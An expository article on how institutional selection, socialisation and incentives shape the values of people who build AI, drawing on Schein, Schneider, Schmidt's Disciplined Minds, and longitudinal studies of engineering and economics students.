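# How universities, companies and governments shape the values of people who build AI, and whether institutional culture affects AI safety

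## How an institution can change what its members value

A fairly small number of researchers and engineers design and train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Universities educated most of these people, companies employ most of them, and governments fund, buy and regulate much of their work. Psychologists and sociologists have studied for decades how organisations affect what their members believe, value and do, mostly in places like banks, factories and hospitals. That research bears on how far universities, companies and governments shape the values of the people who build AI, and on whether a company's culture makes its AI systems safer or more dangerous.

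If nearly everyone at a company seems to share a belief, the company may have persuaded them, or it may have hired people who already held it. Staff may also act on a belief they do not hold, because their pay depends on it. A new training course will do little for a company whose staff agree because of whom it hires.

### Who builds AI

Companies build nearly all of the leading systems. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly review of the field by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, counts 95 notable models for 2025. Industry alone produced 87, and academia alone produced one. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. The research group Epoch AI picks the models on this list by hand, so the count shows a pattern but is not exhaustive. Companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are known as frontier labs.

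Many people enter AI research through a doctorate. Of those who finished an AI PhD in the United States or Canada in 2024, about 63% went into industry, 32% into academia and 2% into government, according to a survey of computing departments reported by Stanford HAI. Many then move among a handful of employers. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes Google Brain, formerly one of Google's AI research groups, as a training ground for people who later built its rivals. Ilya Sutskever left it to co-found OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah worked there before joining OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. By the time such a person runs a research team, several institutions could have shaped their values, and it is hard to tell which ones did.

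### Culture, safety culture and safety climate

Organisational culture means the assumptions, values and habits that members of an organisation share and pass on to newcomers. In *Organizational Culture and Leadership*, the psychologist Edgar Schein (2010) divides culture into three levels by how easily an outsider can see them: visible practices and products, which he calls artifacts; stated beliefs and values; and basic assumptions that members no longer notice.

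Artifacts include the office, the dress code, the ceremonies, the organisation chart and everyday behaviour. They are easy to observe but hard to interpret. Schein's example is that the Egyptians and the Maya both built pyramids, but the Egyptian ones were tombs and the Mayan ones were both tombs and temples. In an AI company, a meeting to review a new model before its release would be an artifact. A visitor could sit through the meeting without learning whether anyone there thought it could stop the release.

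Stated values are what members say they value when asked, such as "Safety comes before speed." Schein warns that such a statement may describe how people really decide, or it may be an aspiration or a rationalisation. Basic assumptions are harder to discover, because members take them for granted and regard anyone who questions them as foreign or crazy. If everyone at a review meeting assumes that the model will ship on the announced date, that assumption will probably influence their decision more than the stated value does.

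Schein also explains how an opinion turns into an assumption. Sales fall at a young company, and a manager says it must advertise more. Her colleagues hear this as one person's view. They try it and sales recover. After this happens a few more times, people forget that the matter was ever open to debate. This process only works where results can test the belief. Schein thinks a group settles moral questions, and questions about events nobody controls, by mutual reinforcement: members find a belief comforting, confirm it to each other, and risk expulsion if they reject it. Some of the most important beliefs in AI can't yet be tested against results either, such as the belief that it is better for a cautious company to build a dangerous technology before a reckless one does.

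Safety culture is the part of an organisation's culture that governs how its members treat danger, errors and warnings. The term dates from the investigation of the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear disaster, according to *The Relationship Between Safety Climate and Performance in Intensive Care Units*. Researchers have never agreed on an exact definition, and *Issues and complexities in safety culture assessment in healthcare* reports more than 51 distinct ones.

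Safety climate is a narrower concept, measured by surveying employees about how much their organisation values safety. In *Organizational Climate and Culture*, Schneider, González-Romá and colleagues trace the measure to a 1980 study by Dov Zohar, who asked workers in Israeli factories about matters such as their managers' attitudes to safety and whether safe conduct affected promotion and status. The workers' answers correlated with safety inspectors' rankings of the same factories, which is some evidence that they were describing real conditions.

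Many authors use "culture" and "climate" interchangeably, which causes confusion. Studying culture in Schein's sense takes interviews and long immersion, while studying climate takes only a questionnaire, so much of the research on accidents relies on climate. *The Safety Attitudes Questionnaire*, a paper on a survey for hospital staff, cautions that questionnaires generally miss behaviour, values and competence. Schein counts climate as an artifact, a product of the group's underlying assumptions. An average score can also mislead. A mean of three out of five may come from a workforce that is lukewarm throughout, or from one in which half the staff trust management on safety and half do not. For this reason, as Schneider and colleagues recount, climate researchers began in the 1980s to report how much the members of a group agree as well as their average answer.

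### Selection, socialisation and incentives

Selection, the sorting of people by who applies, who gets hired and who leaves, can make a group agree even if nobody changes their mind. The best-known account comes from the organisational psychologist Benjamin Schneider, who argued in 1987 that "the people make the place". Schneider (2020) restates the idea in *People Management in Work Organizations*, saying that what an organisation is depends on the people it attracts, the people it selects and the people who stay. Psychologists call this the attraction-selection-attrition model, in which "selection" means only the hiring step. With each round of hiring and leaving, members should become more alike. Schneider expected this to harm organisations eventually by making them ingrown and slow to change.

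The evidence for the model is mixed. In *ASA Theory*, Billsberry (2004) tested the attraction step on 621 people who had applied to nine British utility companies. He compared their values with those of the companies' employees and senior managers, and with those of people looking for similar work elsewhere. Applicants resembled others seeking the same kind of work, but after accounting for that, Billsberry found no sign that they had applied to companies whose values they shared. They seemed to choose an occupation and then apply to whichever employers were available. If the same is true of AI, most of the sorting by values happens when students choose machine learning, and little of it when graduates choose a lab. Utilities may be a poor guide to AI labs, though, since few people join a utility for its mission.

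*Do birds of a feather flock, fly, and continue to fly together?* (Oh, Han and colleagues, 2018) addressed a different weakness. Earlier tests of the model had measured employees only once, so they could show that organisations differed from one another, but not that any organisation's members had grown more alike over time. Using data from several points in time, Oh and colleagues found that members do grow more alike to some degree, and that hiring contributes most to this. Attraction contributed most to the differences between organisations, which seems to conflict with Billsberry's result. But Billsberry measured values, while Oh and colleagues measured personality, where the effect within organisations was strongest for extraversion. Neither study is direct evidence about beliefs such as how dangerous AI is.

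Billsberry cites a study of departures among 939 executives in 93 top management teams at American banks and financial holding companies. Executives who differed more from the rest of their team in age, education and career history were more likely to leave. These characteristics are not values, so this too is only indirect evidence about values.

Socialisation is the process by which members take on a group's beliefs and values after joining it. Schein included it in his formal definition of culture in *Coming to a New Awareness of Organizational Culture*, an article for the MIT Sloan Management Review, where he wrote that members teach newcomers their assumptions as "the correct way to perceive, think, and feel". This teaching need not be deliberate. Billsberry recounts research by the psychologist Theodore Newcomb at an American women's college with a strong liberal tradition, where many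 students from conservative backgrounds adopted liberal attitudes to be liked and accepted by their classmates.

Incentives, the rewards and penalties attached to behaviour, can change what people do without changing what they value. In Schein's account, Hewlett-Packard was famous for preaching consensus and teamwork, but engineers in its computer division found that they had to be competitive and political to get ahead. Schneider describes a construction worker who lays more roof tiles than anyone else by ignoring the safety guidelines, and who gets the most praise for it. Schneider's point is that colleagues will find this unfair. They will also learn what the firm rewards, and a careful roofer may start ignoring the guidelines too while still thinking it wrong.

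These processes overlap in practice. In experiments that Billsberry reviews, people with a strong need to achieve preferred employers that rewarded individual performance, so a bonus scheme may change who applies as well as how staff behave. According to Schein's account, if the corner-cutting roofers finish on time for years without an accident, they will come to see this way of working as normal, so the incentive will have changed their beliefs.

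### A worked example

An invented example shows how the routes add up. Suppose 30% of a company's applicants believe that advanced AI will do more good than harm. The company hires 100 people, 60 of whom hold this belief. Over the next few years 5 believers and 15 non-believers leave, so 55 of the remaining 80 are believers, or 69%. The share has risen from 30% to 69% without anyone changing their mind. If a survey of the 80 then finds 60 believers, or 75%, five people have changed their minds.

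| Stage (invented figures) | Believers | Share | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | – | 30% | – |
| Hires | 60 of 100 | 60% | +30 points |
| After departures | 55 of 80 | 69% | +9 points |
| At the survey | 60 of 80 | 75% | +6 points |

The gap between applicants and staff is 45 points. Hiring explains 30 of them, departures about 9 and changed minds about 6.

If the same company instead hires without regard to the belief, 30 of its 100 recruits are believers. Six believers and 14 non-believers leave, which keeps the share at 30%, or 24 people out of 80. Colleagues then convert 36 of the 56 remaining non-believers. The survey again finds 60 believers among 80 employees, but this time the whole 45-point difference comes from people changing their minds. Someone who had only the survey and the figure for applicants could not tell which of the two cases had happened.

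Researchers could see who changed, and in which direction, by questioning all 100 recruits in their first week and again each year. The original example gives only a net figure of five, which could mean that eight people gained the belief and three lost it. Repeated questioning would not show that the company caused the change, because the staff also read the news, and an impressive new model might have persuaded them wherever they worked.

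Comparing hires with rejected applicants helps with that problem. In the original example, five of the 25 non-believers who stayed at the company adopted the belief. If a fifth of the rejected non-believers also adopted it over the same years, working there probably made no difference. The best comparison is with people who narrowly missed a job, since they are most like the hires. Data on rejected applicants also show how strongly hiring favours a belief. If 400 people had applied, 120 of them believers, the company would have hired half of the believers and only one in seven of the others. But its managers may not have cared about the belief, because believers might have had more of the relevant experience. To study who applies in the first place, researchers need data on people who never applied. Billsberry faults an earlier study of job seekers for lacking such a group.

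Interviews with people who left can help explain why they did. In the example, 15 of the 40 non-believers left but only 5 of the 60 believers did. The numbers alone don't show whether the non-believers left over the disagreement or for better pay, or whether any of the 20 leavers had changed their minds before going. Former employees can also speak more freely than current ones, which matters because the calculations assume honest answers. Where a belief helps a career, some staff will profess it without holding it, and a survey will count them as converts.

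Findings about AI researchers often come from asking people their views only once. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, found that researchers at frontier labs mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics were more divided and people who had left frontier labs held mixed views. Doubters may leave the labs or never join, or working there may make people confident. Lab staff may also have seen unreleased systems that academics haven't, in which case the gap reflects better information more than culture.

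Even a complete study of one company would miss what shaped its employees' values before they applied. Schein points out that new members bring what they learned from earlier groups, their education and their occupation. The 30% of applicants who already held the belief may have acquired it years earlier at a university or a previous employer, so an institution may have changed their minds even if the company did not.

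## The argument that institutions mould people early

Two American books argue that schools and universities shape people to suit their future employers years before any company hires them. The economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis wrote about schools in 1976. Jeff Schmidt, an editor at the magazine *Physics Today* with a doctorate in physics, wrote about graduate schools and the professions in 2000. Neither book is about AI, but Schmidt took most of his examples from physics, where, as in machine learning, many people spend years on a doctorate and then work for a large employer or on its grants.

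### Schools and the habits of work

Bowles and Gintis (1976), in *Schooling in Capitalist America*, argued that schools prepare children for work far more through daily routine than through the content of lessons. They held that relations between teacher and pupil resemble those between manager and worker, and called this the correspondence principle. ReviseSociology's *Bowles and Gintis* (2017), a summary for students, gives four parallels. Pupils learn to obey, and they get used to a hierarchy in which others make the decisions. They work for grades, as employees work for wages, whether or not the task interests them. The timetable divides knowledge into subjects, as a factory divides production into jobs.

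Bowles and Gintis argue that schools teach different habits depending on the job a pupil is likely to get. In their account, workers at the bottom of a company have to follow rules, those in the middle have to be dependable without constant supervision, and those at the top have to adopt the company's norms as their own. Secondary schools supervise pupils closely, while elite universities leave students to organise much of their own work. On this theory, someone with a doctorate, who has spent years in the freer setting, has learned to want what an employer wants and has had less practice in taking orders.

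Part of the evidence came from a New York high school. Among pupils with similar test scores, teachers there gave higher grades to those whose classmates described them as dependable and persevering, and lower grades to those described as creative or independent. This shows what the teachers rewarded, but not that the pupils changed, because they may have been dependable before they arrived. Bowles and Gintis (2002) acknowledged that their book had not explored how individual pupils learn such habits. They also held that later research had confirmed their view that these traits matter more than cognitive skills for success at school and work, though this is still disputed.

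### Why employers want more than skill

*Disciplined Minds* (Schmidt, 2000) applies a similar argument to highly educated employees. A manager can write exact rules for an assembly line, but not for a teacher who gets an unexpected question or a scientist who has to choose the next experiment. In those jobs, the employer needs someone who will choose as the employer would. Schmidt calls this quality ideological discipline, a trained readiness to apply an employer's outlook without instructions. He thinks it distinguishes professionals from other workers more than their technical knowledge does.

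*Review of Jeff Schmidt's Disciplined Minds* (Martin, 2001) quotes at length one of Schmidt's examples, the schoolteacher. A computer could present the official curriculum, but a school wants someone who will also apply the outlook behind it in situations it doesn't cover. The teacher seems neutral because she never challenges that outlook. A person who writes the instructions for rating a chatbot's answers is in a similar position. She decides many times a day whether an answer is too cautious or too frank, and her manager can check only a few of those decisions.

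Schmidt supports the point with stories of people with fake credentials, some working as doctors, who got by because they had the right attitudes. These stories prove less than he suggests, because employers probably caught the unskilled impostors early, so those who lasted long enough to appear in such stories could do the work.

### The physics exam

Schmidt argues that universities select for ideological discipline at each stage of training. On standardised admission tests, applicants must pick the "best" answer, so they have to share the testers' values or guess them. His most detailed case is the qualifying exam that physics students must pass to earn a doctorate. Time is short, and students prepare by memorising tricks that are useful only on exam problems, as Martin explains in a second review. The problems are fragments of real ones that emphasise theory, and a student can solve them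 all without asking why anybody would want the answers.

One physics student in the book prepared by studying books instead of old exam papers and looking for original ways to solve traditional problems. He failed the exam, could no longer register for classes, and lost his job as a teaching assistant, according to O'Conor's (2000) review, also titled *Disciplined Minds*. Schmidt concludes that the exam looks like a neutral test of knowledge but measures whether students will do tedious, abstract work chosen by others. He quotes a tenured physicist who thought discipline and tenacity were the important qualities in a physicist.

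The exam also affects the years before it, because students learn whatever it rewards. Over time, Schmidt says, they acquire "assignable curiosity", the ability to take an interest in any question someone else sets. Martin gives the example of an essay on symbolism in a novel. A good student works equally hard whether the teacher assigns Jane Austen or Nadine Gordimer, and doesn't think of writing about something else.

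Students who do not fit in often leave without protest. A teacher may advise a student who follows her own interests to work harder on standard problems, and the student then decides "for herself" that she does not want that life. Schmidt calls this "cooling out" and uses it to explain the lack of protest.

In another review titled *Disciplined Minds*, Downes (2002) found the exam chapters the strongest part of the book but explained narrow exams more simply. Calculations are easy to set and mark. Professors at leading universities compete on research, so they have little reason to write better questions, and they benefit from students who will put up with long hours of dull work. Downes adds that the exam could have the effect Schmidt describes even if nobody intended it.

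That is a fair defence, but the story of the failed student supports a narrower claim than Schmidt's. The student prepared badly for the exam, and the story doesn't show that he objected to what physicists do for their employers. A student who does object can memorise past exam papers as well as anyone, and Schmidt himself got through graduate school with his radical politics intact.

### Military money and the feeling of freedom

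Schmidt's other main case is research funding. By his figures, the federal government paid for almost 80% of American physics research and development. He argues that many professors could move to a military laboratory without changing the social or scientific significance of their work, though it would badly damage their public image.

Schmidt describes a process in which nobody has to give an order. Scientists work out which of their ideas a military agency would find useful and write proposals around them. The agency funds the proposals it likes, and each scientist experiences the resulting project as his or her own. *A Review of Jeff Schmidt's Disciplined Minds* (Stern, 2001), summarising this part of the book, notes that specialisation helps this process because each researcher handles a fragment and only the people in charge put the fragments together. Scientists also tend to leave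 the practical use out of their project descriptions, which makes it easier to believe that they set the agenda.

Schmidt thinks training changes what people want. Students arrive optimistic and idealistic, then set their ideals aside to get through. Many end up looking mainly for enough pay to compensate for the goals they gave up. In his view, they feel free because they no longer want anything their institution would forbid.

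A scientist could write the same proposal just to get the grant, without changing their values. In a short review of *Disciplined Minds* for the Forum on Physics & Society, the physicist Elizabeth Pugel points out that people can believe in an institution's outlook all the time or only during working hours. Schmidt's evidence on funding does not distinguish between these two groups. A better test would be to see what scientists study when they get money without conditions. Those who continue with military problems have probably come to care about them, while those who switch were working on them for the money.

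Schmidt assumes that professionals absorb the outlook of people who already hold power, and he wants them to resist it. But if professionals apply whatever outlook their employer has, engineers who would cut corners at a careless company would work cautiously at one with cautious managers. Changing the managers might then do more for safety than changing how universities teach.

### Does training make people less critical?

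If universities mould people as Schmidt says, students should object less to their field's purposes as their training goes on. Those who drop out should have objected more than those who finish. Graduates' values should also be hard to change, because otherwise employers could undo the university's influence in a few years.

Schmidt argues that education makes people less critical, citing opinion polls from the Vietnam War in which people with more college education were more likely to support the war. One-off polls cannot show that anyone's views changed. S-USIH's *who protests war* (2013), a post on a historians' blog, recounts a 1979 study by William Lunch and Peter Sperlich, who found that the youngest Americans polled were the most likely to support the war. Young adults in the 1960s had generally stayed in education longer than their parents, so some of the apparent effect of education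 may also be an effect of age.

Professionals also have a reputation for liberal opinions, which seems to count against Schmidt. He replies that they are liberal about distant matters such as foreign policy but conservative about their own work. Martin agrees, and asks how many doctors would make it easier for experienced nurses to practise medicine. Probably few would, but doctors have an obvious interest in keeping nurses out, and some will sincerely worry about patients. Neither motive depends on medical school having made doctors obedient.

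People may also lose their early ideals because they come to see flaws in them. Washington City Paper's review describes students who went to law school or graduate school hoping to do good and now talk about the intellectual satisfaction of protecting record companies from internet rivals. The reviewer asks whether graduate school destroyed their ideals or whether the students, "older and wiser", had found a weakness in those ideals. Only repeated surveys of the same students, with a comparison group, could separate these explanations. Surveys that follow engineering students through their degrees come closer to this than anything in Schmidt's book.

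Schmidt's evidence that leavers differ from stayers is his own observation. As a graduate student, he decided to write the book because the classmates most concerned about other people seemed the most likely to drop out or be expelled, while self-centred and narrowly focused ones did well. Stern, a historian, had also seen talented people forced out for failing to conform. But he had also seen professors give students almost unlimited freedom to think and write, and he wanted data on which was more common. He also faults Schmidt for not following up the people who left. Stern suspects that most of them entered other professions, in which case the professions as a whole kept the critics that physics may have lost.

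Even good data on people who leave would not show whether universities mould their students, because selection alone could produce uncritical graduates, and it could begin at admission. Stern notes that many people take professional degrees part-time while working because they want the pay and status, and that they know the compromises ahead. Professors do not have to talk such students out of their ideals. In Schmidt's account, universities both filter and mould students, but his evidence for filtering is stronger.

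### What the reviewers made of it

Sympathetic reviewers raised some of the same problems as critical ones. O'Conor called the book powerful and provocative, but said its central weakness was that Schmidt never explained how he had collected his interviews. She also thought he generalised too much from physics and paid too little attention to working professionals who resist. Schmidt compares graduate school to a cult, citing features such as long hours, isolation from friends and unquestioned authority, but says his own time there was rewarding. Without knowing how he chose his interviewees, a reader can't tell whether his experience or theirs was typical.

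Martin, who has a doctorate in theoretical physics, defends the approach. He thinks Schmidt argues as a theoretical physicist would, by deriving conclusions from a framework, and that the analysis is rigorous in its own terms. But even a valid derivation is not evidence of how often professors behave as Schmidt assumes. Martin's reservation is that the book is mostly about the United States. In some European countries patronage matters much more, and an exam can seem egalitarian by comparison. This limits how far the argument applies to AI, because AI researchers trained in many countries.

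Stern wrote the most hostile of these reviews. He objected to Schmidt's tone, his neglect of earlier scholarship and his lack of statistics, but thought nobody should dismiss the argument without considering it. He wrote that most professionals have at times done what an institution wanted while disagreeing with its goals. This supports Schmidt's account of how professionals behave, but people who comply while disagreeing have kept their values.

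### Professionals who object

Schmidt's own career only partly fits his theory. He opened the book by saying that he had written it partly on "stolen" office time, and *Physics Today* fired him after 19 years. Downes reports that Schmidt's appraisals had been satisfactory or better and that he was two months ahead of his objectives. More than 750 scientists and others protested his dismissal. The firing fits Schmidt's view that employers punish dissent. But he had kept his politics through a doctorate and two decades of employment, and many of the protesters had presumably been through similar training.

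Schmidt explains dissenters by saying that a few radicals slip through training and others become radical at work, but this could account for any number of them. Stern also complains that in Schmidt's scheme only people who accept Schmidt's vision can count as free. Schmidt would see a scientist who likes military research and has thought hard about it as someone whose training had succeeded.

The claim can be tested if it is about how often people object. Some AI workers, for instance, have organised protests against their employers' contracts. Researchers could compare employees with and without doctorates who are the same age and do similar jobs at the same company. If Schmidt is right, those with doctorates should be less likely to sign a petition against a project. Researchers would also need to account for job security, since a person whose visa depends on the job has a strong reason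 to keep quiet, regardless of education.

### When attitudes settle

The idea that values are hard to change after early adulthood has better evidence behind it, though that evidence mostly concerns politics. According to the impressionable-years hypothesis, people's attitudes change easily in late adolescence and early adulthood, then quickly become stable and stay that way. Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin tested this in *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change* (1989), using surveys in which the same American adults were interviewed more than once in the 1950s, the 1970s and 1980. People sometimes answer a question differently the second time even though their opinion has not changed, so they estimated and removed this error. The youngest adults had the least stable attitudes. The results did not support a rival hypothesis that people gradually become more resistant to change throughout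 their lives.

In a later study, published in 1998, Penny Visser and Krosnick found that people were most resistant to change in middle age and became more open to it again in old age. For the people who build AI, the early years matter more. An undergraduate degree usually falls well inside the impressionable period, and a qualifying exam in the early years of a doctorate falls near its end. This timing makes it more likely that schools and colleges mould people's values than that graduate schools do. Companies may also have an influence, since an engineer who joins a lab at 22 may be as impressionable as a new doctoral student.

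Long studies of educated people also find that political attitudes are fairly stable. David Sears and Carolyn Funk (1999) used data on a group of Californians whom psychologists had followed since identifying them as gifted children. The group's political leanings mostly persisted from about age 30 to retirement. In the early 1960s, Theodore Newcomb went back to the women he had studied at a liberal college in the 1930s and found that most of those who had left as liberals were still liberal. He thought this was partly because they had chosen husbands and friends who agreed with them. If he was right, early attitudes can last because people seek out company that supports them, and someone who later joins a very different group may change again.

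The college also moved its students away from the views they had grown up with. Institutions may be able to influence people in early adulthood, but that influence will not necessarily make them more obedient, which is the effect Schmidt expects.

In one of the larger recent tests of whether attitudes settle early, Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey (2020) examined how the same Americans answered 183 General Social Survey questions about attitudes and behaviour in repeated interviews between 2006 and 2014. Most of the changes were short-lived or came from measurement error, which fits the idea that attitudes settle early. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people and on high-profile public issues. The danger of advanced AI is now such an issue, and many people who work in the field first had to think about it as adults. Their general values may have been settled by the time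 they left university, while their views on AI risk were still open to change.

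## What university training does to students' values

Schmidt's account of graduate school rests largely on stories and what he saw as a student. Other researchers have surveyed the same students at the beginning and end of a degree or course, which shows whether their values changed. Most of this research covers engineers and economists, and less of it covers computer scientists, who are more likely to build AI.

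### Engineering students and the public

The sociologist Erin Cech studied students who began engineering degrees in 2003 at four American colleges: MIT, the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, Smith College and Olin College. The FuturePaths research project surveyed them every year. In *Trained to Disengage?* (2010), Cech analysed the answers of 245 students. Her better-known article, *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014), covered 326, more than half of them at MIT.

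Cech measured four beliefs about public welfare and found that all four weakened. For three, students rated how much each of the following matters to a successful career: professional and ethical responsibilities, understanding the consequences of technology, and understanding how people use machines. The fourth, which she calls social consciousness, is the average importance that students personally attach to improving society, being active in their community, promoting racial understanding and helping people in need.

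| Belief (2010 analysis) | Scale | First year | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional and ethical responsibilities | 1–5 | 4.31 | 4.19 (year 3) | −0.12 |
| Understanding the consequences of technology | 1–5 | 4.39 | 3.94 (year 3) | −0.45 |
| Understanding how people use machines | 1–5 | 4.28 | 3.55 (year 3) | −0.73 |
| Social consciousness | 1–4 | 2.90 | 2.72 (year 4) | −0.18 |

Selection cannot easily explain these figures, because the analysis compares earlier and later answers from the same students, all of whom stayed in engineering. But the two largest falls are on questions about careers. A third-year student who gives a lower rating to understanding how people use machines may have learned what employers reward, and may still care about users as much as before. Social consciousness is closer to a measure of values, and it fell less. One of its four parts, the importance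 of improving society, fell by only 0.08.

The project also questioned a smaller group 18 months after graduation, when they had engineering jobs. In *Does Engineering School Lower Student Concern for Public Welfare?*, a 2014 interview for the National Society of Professional Engineers, Cech said their concern was still much lower than when they entered college.

### Why concern might have fallen

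Students also rated, on a four-point scale, how much their programme emphasised different areas. First-years' ratings averaged 3.73 for foundations in maths and science and 2.81 for ethical and social issues. Students who saw more emphasis on ethics, policy and a broad education in their first year had higher social consciousness in their fourth, and it had fallen less. Cech concluded that the lack of emphasis on these areas helped to cause the decline.

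Her data don't establish that. The calculations adjust for which college a student attended, so they largely compare students who saw the same college differently. Someone who arrives caring about society may notice ethical content in a course that a classmate misses, and would probably still score high in the final year. This explains less well why such students' scores fell less, but that link was weak. Perceived emphasis, college and gender together accounted for about 6% of the variation in how much students' social consciousness changed. The women's college in the sample put the most emphasis on ethics and related subjects, according to IEEE Spectrum, and its students' concern still declined.

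Cech attributes the decline to a "culture of disengagement" that rests on three ideas. The first, depoliticisation, is the belief that engineers can and should keep social and political questions out of technical work. Students learn this implicitly when a homework problem about a bridge leaves out who will use it and who will live beneath it. The second is that technical and social skills are separate, and that technical skills are worth more. The third is meritocracy, the belief that talent and effort decide who succeeds. An engineer who believes this can conclude that the poor are to blame for their poverty, and so has little reason to think about it.

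A graduate student told Cech about a laboratory that was building facial recognition software to help autistic children learn to read emotions. When pupils from a lower-income high school visited, the software failed for several of them, and one remarked that it did not work on Black people. Everyone in the laboratory was white, and nobody had thought to test it on darker skin. Cech calls this bad engineering as well as a social failing, because the software did not do its job. The story fits the idea that engineers treat understanding users as another field's job, but the researchers may have been careless for other reasons. Cech's survey measured what programmes emphasised, so it did not show whether students had adopted her three ideas.

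The study also had no comparison group of students in other subjects, so it cannot rule out that young adults become more cynical whatever they study. Cech told IEEE Spectrum that this was possible, but that it would still be a problem if engineering schools failed to counteract it. That criticism is reasonable, but it is weaker than the claim that the schools caused the decline.

### A repeat with a different result

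For *Measures of Ethics and Social Responsibility Among Undergraduate Engineering Students* (2024), Howland, Jesiek and colleagues asked students at four other American universities nearly the same four questions about social consciousness as Cech. The average among 278 students was 2.97 in their first year, in 2015, and 2.95 in their last, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In Cech's larger sample, the average fell from 2.94 to 2.74.

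Other answers moved in the opposite direction from Cech's findings. By their final year, more students disagreed that an engineer's first duty is to the employer, and more disagreed that users are solely responsible for risky uses of new technologies such as social networks. Students' readiness to excuse unethical behaviour did not change overall, although they became more inclined to pass responsibility to others. At every stage, they ranked health and safety as the most important consideration in engineering and social considerations as the least important.

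The two groups of students went to different universities 12 years apart, and either difference could explain the conflicting results. The later group was at university during the 2016 presidential election and a national argument about race, which Howland and colleagues suggest may be why its members came to care more about politics and racial understanding. The survey was also voluntary, and 757 students answered the first round. Those who later dropped out had started with similar answers to those who stayed, but their views may have changed differently afterwards. Howland and colleagues credit ethics teaching with helping to keep students' concern steady, though they had no comparison group either. Together, the two studies make it hard to argue that an engineering degree generally makes students care less about the public.

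A third study is under way at California State University. *Longitudinal Impact of Engineering Education on Sociopolitical Concern* (Wilson and Bowen, 2025) describes a plan to survey students every year at five of its campuses, starting in autumn 2025, using Cech's questions. The survey also asks what students think of military contractors on campus. The colleges Cech studied were mostly white and wealthy, while about half of California State's undergraduates receive federal grants for students from low-income families. Following a first-year class through a four-year degree will take until about 2029, and the plan does not include students outside engineering.

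In *A Critical Discussion of Student Ethical Responsibility and University Militarism*, Wilson and Bowen (2026) argue that universities make weapons work seem like any other career. They suspect that for many students, the need for a secure income outweighs moral doubts. If so, these students take weapons jobs without changing their values, and a survey of social consciousness would not detect this.

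Graduate training may also push some people away from their field. *Witnessing “De-Socialization” (2026)* found that engineering doctoral students who were thinking of quitting became less integrated into graduate school over time, whereas standard theory predicts that all students become more integrated. This partly supports Schmidt's observation that graduate school loses people who don't fit, although the students may have doubted their supervisors or their prospects rather than the purposes of engineering.

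### Does economics make students selfish?

Researchers have used economics students for the most thorough tests of whether a degree changes students' values or attracts people who already hold them. Introductory economics textbooks describe people as rational and self-interested, so studying them might make students more selfish. Experimenters can test this by measuring how generous students are with real money.

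Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan (1993) made the best-known case that studying economics changes people. According to the summary in *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?* (Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen, 1996), economics students were more likely to free ride (benefit from a shared effort without contributing). Students gave less cooperative answers to a survey after an introductory economics course, and professional economists reported giving less to charity than other academics.

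Yezer and colleagues doubted that games and surveys show how people behave, so they left envelopes of cash in university classrooms as if lost. Economics students returned more than half of them, and students in other subjects returned under a third. A student may learn that taking the money is the "right" move in a classroom game and still return a stranger's envelope. *Does Economics Make You a Bad Person* (2014), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, raises a similar doubt about a 2011 set of experiments. In those experiments, people condemned greed less strongly just after reading a short passage of economics. These readers may have changed what they said about greed without changing how they felt or acted.

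Even a real difference in generosity between economics students and others could have existed before their first lecture. The psychologist Adam Grant describes a study of more than 28,000 students in Switzerland, in which 62% of economics students had donated at least once to help needy students, compared with 69% of students in other subjects. Among new students who had not yet attended a lecture, the figures were 71% and 75%. Much of the gap was therefore there at the start, though teaching may have widened it.

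*Does studying economics make you selfish?* (Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues, 2024) separated the two more carefully. The study surveyed 207 students at the University of Massachusetts Amherst at the beginning and end of a semester. Some were taking one of four intermediate microeconomics courses, and the rest were taking a nutrition course. The survey included games with real money, in which students could be generous or selfish and could also earn money by correctly guessing what others would do.

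The calculation, known as difference-in-differences, is simple:

effect of the course = (change among economics students) − (change among nutrition students)

Subtracting each group's starting point removes any difference that existed before the course. Subtracting the nutrition students' change removes whatever affected everyone that semester, such as news or approaching exams. The engineering studies lacked this comparison. The comparison assumes that, without the course, the economics students would have changed as much as the nutrition students did.

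At the start of the semester, the economics students had a much more favourable opinion of markets than the nutrition students, held slightly more right-wing views and were slightly less generous. Over the semester, both groups changed by about the same amount. The economics course had no discernible effect on students' selfishness or on how selfish they expected others to be, whatever the lecturer taught. In *Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?*, Girardi (2024) mentions one possible exception, that economics students became less opposed to a very restrictive statement about immigration, but he considers that result inconclusive.

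One semester may be too short to change students' values, and students in an intermediate course had probably already come across the model of people as self-interested. Yoram Bauman and Elaina Rose (2011) found some sign of an earlier effect in donations by students at the University of Washington. Economics majors gave less because less generous students tended to choose the subject, but students from other subjects gave less after taking an economics class.

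If computer science is like economics, its students will differ from others partly because of who enrols, and a single technical course won't change their values much. A machine-learning student who thinks that markets and new technology usually make life better may well have thought so at 18. The economics results are weaker evidence about the effect of four years in a department, with its friendships, internships and ideas about which careers are worth having.

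### Learning which jobs to want

Universities can also affect which employers students apply to. For *Career Funneling*, Binder, Davis and Bloom (2016) interviewed 56 students and recent graduates of Harvard and Stanford about how they had chosen their first jobs. Nearly half of the Harvard graduates who entered work in 2014 went into finance, consulting or technology. Yet only two of the interviewees had known much about finance when they arrived at university, and none had known about consulting. They had used technology companies' products but had little idea what jobs there involved.

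Binder and colleagues describe four steps. Students arrive with high ambitions and little information, so they are easy to influence. Each autumn they see recruiters arrive and their cleverest friends compete for jobs, and many join in for fear of missing out. They then come to treat these jobs as a sign of success and security. Finally, they look down on jobs outside the competition. One Stanford graduate who cared deeply about equality in education gave up on training as a teacher because she felt someone with her degree couldn't "just" be a teacher.

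Companies pay for part of this process. At Stanford, technology firms paid a group run by the computer science department, in some cases tens of thousands of dollars a year, for access to its career fair and the right to hold information sessions. One student counted about ten sessions a week in the autumn. Harvard had less technology recruiting and sent fewer graduates into the industry. Stanford's location and its students' existing interests must explain some of the difference, but Binder and colleagues met students at both universities who had not considered such a career before they arrived.

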